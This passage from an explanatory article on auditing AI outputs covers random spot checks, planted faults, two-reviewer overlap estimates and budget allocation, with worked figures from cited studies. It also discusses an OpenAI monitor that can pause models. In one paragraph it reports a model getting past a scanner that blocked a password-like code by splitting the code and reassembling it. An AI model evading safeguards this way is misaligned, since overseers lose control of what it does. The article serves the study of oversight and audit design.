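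Audits are much more useful when misses are common. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI fact-checker was wrong on about 8% of the sentences it decided alone. A random audit of 100 of those sentences would probably have found seven or eight errors, if the auditors were as good as the study's specially trained raters.

Long outputs are a further difficulty, because a reader usually wants to know whether a whole report is sound, not what share of its claims are false. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, worked out what a clean partial check implies about the whole. Suppose a report contains n claims and a reviewer checks b of them at random. A sound report has no false claims and always passes. An unsound one has f false claims, and passes only if the reviewer happens to pick none of them, which has probability

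q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n. If p is the probability that the report is sound before the check, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | passed) = p / [p + (1 − p)q]

The next table assumes that half of all reports are sound and that each of the others has two false claims.

| Claims in the report | Chance that an unsound report passes a check of 5 claims | Probability that a report that passed is sound | Checks needed for that probability to reach 90% |
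|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 53 |

With 80 claims, passing the check barely raises the probability that a report is sound from its starting value of 50%. The reviewer would have to check about two thirds of the report, whatever its length, to be 90% sure that it was sound. A writer could make an unsound report more likely to pass by adding true claims. The problem is much milder if the number of false claims grows in proportion to the report's length. When a fifth of the claims in every unsound report were false, the probability that a passing report was sound fell only from 82% at ten claims to 76% at 80.

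Bańka and Chudziak also simulated audits on sets of claims with known labels, and the results matched the formula. The match confirms the arithmetic but adds little evidence about real AI reports, in which errors may cluster and reviewers may miss some of the false claims they check.

Random checks still have one advantage over a fixed checklist, because the AI cannot prepare for them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J, however cleverly the AI argues. But if only one of 100 requirements is violated, the organiser would have to check 95 of them for a 95% chance of finding the conflict.

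Some problems allow a much better random check. To test whether C is the product of two matrices A and B, one can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time, so 20 repetitions leave less than one chance in a million of missing the error. The test works because a single wrong entry affects the result for many vectors. A false sentence in a report usually doesn't change the other sentences, so a reviewer has to check that particular sentence to find the error.

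### Planted faults

Bombs in cabin bags are so rare that random audits would reveal almost nothing about how often airport screeners miss them. Many airports instead use software that projects a stored X-ray image of a weapon onto the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this is also meant to improve detection, because people are more likely to miss threats when they are rare and screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on their performance. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected weapons.

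This figure may be too favourable, because some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all of these, they missed about 18% of the realistic images, compared with 12% overall. They might miss even more weapons that someone had hidden with care. The study did not measure whether the projections help screeners find real weapons.

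Programmers use planted faults to test their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that fault. The branch outcomes mentioned at the start, which tests ran but did not check, are gaps of this kind. But the tool follows simple rules, so its changes may not resemble the faults that arise when a programmer misunderstands what the program is for.

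Planted faults can also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system found 54 of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted, or 60%. In 60 unaltered papers it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them. If the system finds real mistakes as often as planted ones, then

total real mistakes ≈ 263 / 0.60 ≈ 438

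which means that it missed about 175, or three per paper. With only 90 planted mistakes, chance alone puts the total anywhere from about 380 to 530.

A larger uncertainty is whether real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. The system caught 67% of the planted mistakes in formulas but 54% of those in cross-references, so its success depends on the kind of mistake, and the people who plant mistakes choose the kinds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers of manuscripts with a fixed list of error types. One type changes a number in the abstract so that it contradicts the results, and another reverses a conclusion but leaves the statements that support the original one in place. A reviewer could find both by looking for contradictions within the paper. A paper built on invented data might contain no contradictions, so good results on these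 two types are weak evidence that a reviewer would notice the invented data.

OpenAI's response to the GitHub failure has the same limitation. The company built a monitor that follows everything a model does during a task and can pause it, then tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence about failures like the earlier ones, but a model that works around checks can produce faults that no earlier test included. In one of the earlier failures, the model got around a scanner that was blocking a password-like code by splitting the code in two and reassembling it later.

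### Two checks and their overlap

Neither random audits nor planted faults are needed to get a rough estimate of the misses if two independent reviewers examine the same work. Suppose the first finds 40 faults, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, the 30 found are half of the total, which must be 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different faults, so about ten remain. In general,

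estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces its use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues' study of 13 review sessions. The researchers could not check their estimates because the true number of defects in those sessions was unknown.

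An experiment with planted errors makes such a check possible. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that an AI model had written. One review came from a new session of the same model and the other from a model made by a different company. Together they found 85 of the errors, 35 of which both had found. The estimated total is highest if each found the same number, 60, which gives

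60 × 60 / 35 ≈ 103

The estimate was therefore at most 103, but the true number was 150. Someone relying on it would have expected at most 18 errors to remain, but there were 65.

The estimate is too low because the reviewers tended to find the same errors. If each had found 60 errors independently, they would have shared about 24, not 35. Errors that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. Errors that are hard for both don't affect the calculation.

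More similar reviewers give a more reassuring but less accurate estimate of the total number of errors. Two separate reviews by the original model found 64 errors between them. Song reports that reviews by the same model shared about 52% of their combined findings, compared with 41% for the mixed pair. With 64 errors found and a 52% overlap, the estimated total is only about 70. Better models may not solve the problem, since Song cites research in which larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

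False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. When ecologists misread a genetic sample, they record an animal that does not exist and so never turns up again. Reviewers who report faults that are not real have the same effect. If each reviewer in the first example had also reported ten false faults, with none in common, the estimate would have risen from 60 to 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. An estimate that looks about right could therefore result from two errors that cancel out.

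Adding more reviewers does not remove a blind spot that they all share. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine selections of relevant studies for a review, made by people and language models. Of 316 studies known to be relevant, seven appeared in only one selection, and it was always one made by a human workflow. A comparison of the AI selections alone would have missed all seven. The full comparison also could not count relevant studies that everyone had missed, because a study could be confirmed as relevant only if one of the original screening workflows had selected it.

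Auditors can measure shared errors directly by establishing the right answer for every case in a sample, including those on which both reviewers agree, but the sample must be large. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example in which clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and an AI model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The paper proposes that a hospital set a limit on shared errors and require the audit to show with confidence that the rate is below it. In the example, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass an audit of 1,000 cases 3% of the time and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time.

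### Dividing a fixed budget

Most organisations that review AI outputs cannot examine them all, so they have to choose which ones to review. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and an automated check flags 500, of which 60% are faulty. Of the other 9,500, 1% (95 outputs) are also faulty, but nobody knows this. The organisation can carefully review only 300 outputs.

| Flagged outputs reviewed | Random unflagged outputs reviewed | Faults found, on average | Upper limit on unflagged faults if the audit finds none |
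|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 180 | None |
| 240 | 60 | 145 | About 460 |
| 150 | 150 | 92 | About 190 |
| 0 | 300 | 3 | About 94 |

Reviewing only flagged outputs finds the most faults and shows how often the flags are right, but the results would be the same whether the unflagged outputs contained no faults or 2,000. Reviewing only unflagged outputs gives a fair idea of the number of misses but finds almost nothing to correct. Moving 60 reviews from flagged to unflagged outputs would find about 35 fewer faults, but the organisation would probably notice if something had gone badly wrong. If 5% of unflagged outputs were faulty, 60 reviews would find at least one fault 95% of the time. At the actual rate of 1%, they would find none more than half the time.

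An organisation can make an audit easier to carry out by spreading it over time. If it reviews sixty items a week for ten weeks and finds no errors, it can estimate that the error rate is below about 0.5%, as long as neither the AI nor its work changes. A new version of the model could have a different error rate, and the old audits would not show it.

The audit can also sample some unflagged outputs at a higher rate than others. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 are long sessions in which an agent could do serious damage. The organisation could review one in ten of these and one in 100 of the other 9,000, or 140 in all. Each fault found in the first group counts as ten, and each in the second as 100. If reviewers find three faults in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 130 faults. Reviewing the risky sessions more often does not bias this total, but the estimate is very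 uncertain because 100 of the 130 depend on a single case. The weighting works only if every output has some chance of selection, so an audit that never reviews short sessions cannot estimate the faults in them.

Planted faults can show how much the reviewers miss. If the organisation slips 20 known faults into the audit and the reviewers catch ten, it should roughly double its estimate of the number of real faults. The reviewers must not be able to tell which faults are planted. This may be harder than in baggage screening, because a session in which an agent misbehaves can run for hours, and a planted one has to look real throughout.

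OpenAI's monitor for long-running models directs people to the sessions it has paused, so they probably spend most of their attention on flagged work. The company reported in July that it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access to the model. How reassuring this is depends on how many unflagged sessions people read closely, which OpenAI did not report. If they read 60 at random and found no serious circumvention, it could still have occurred in up to 5% of unflagged sessions.
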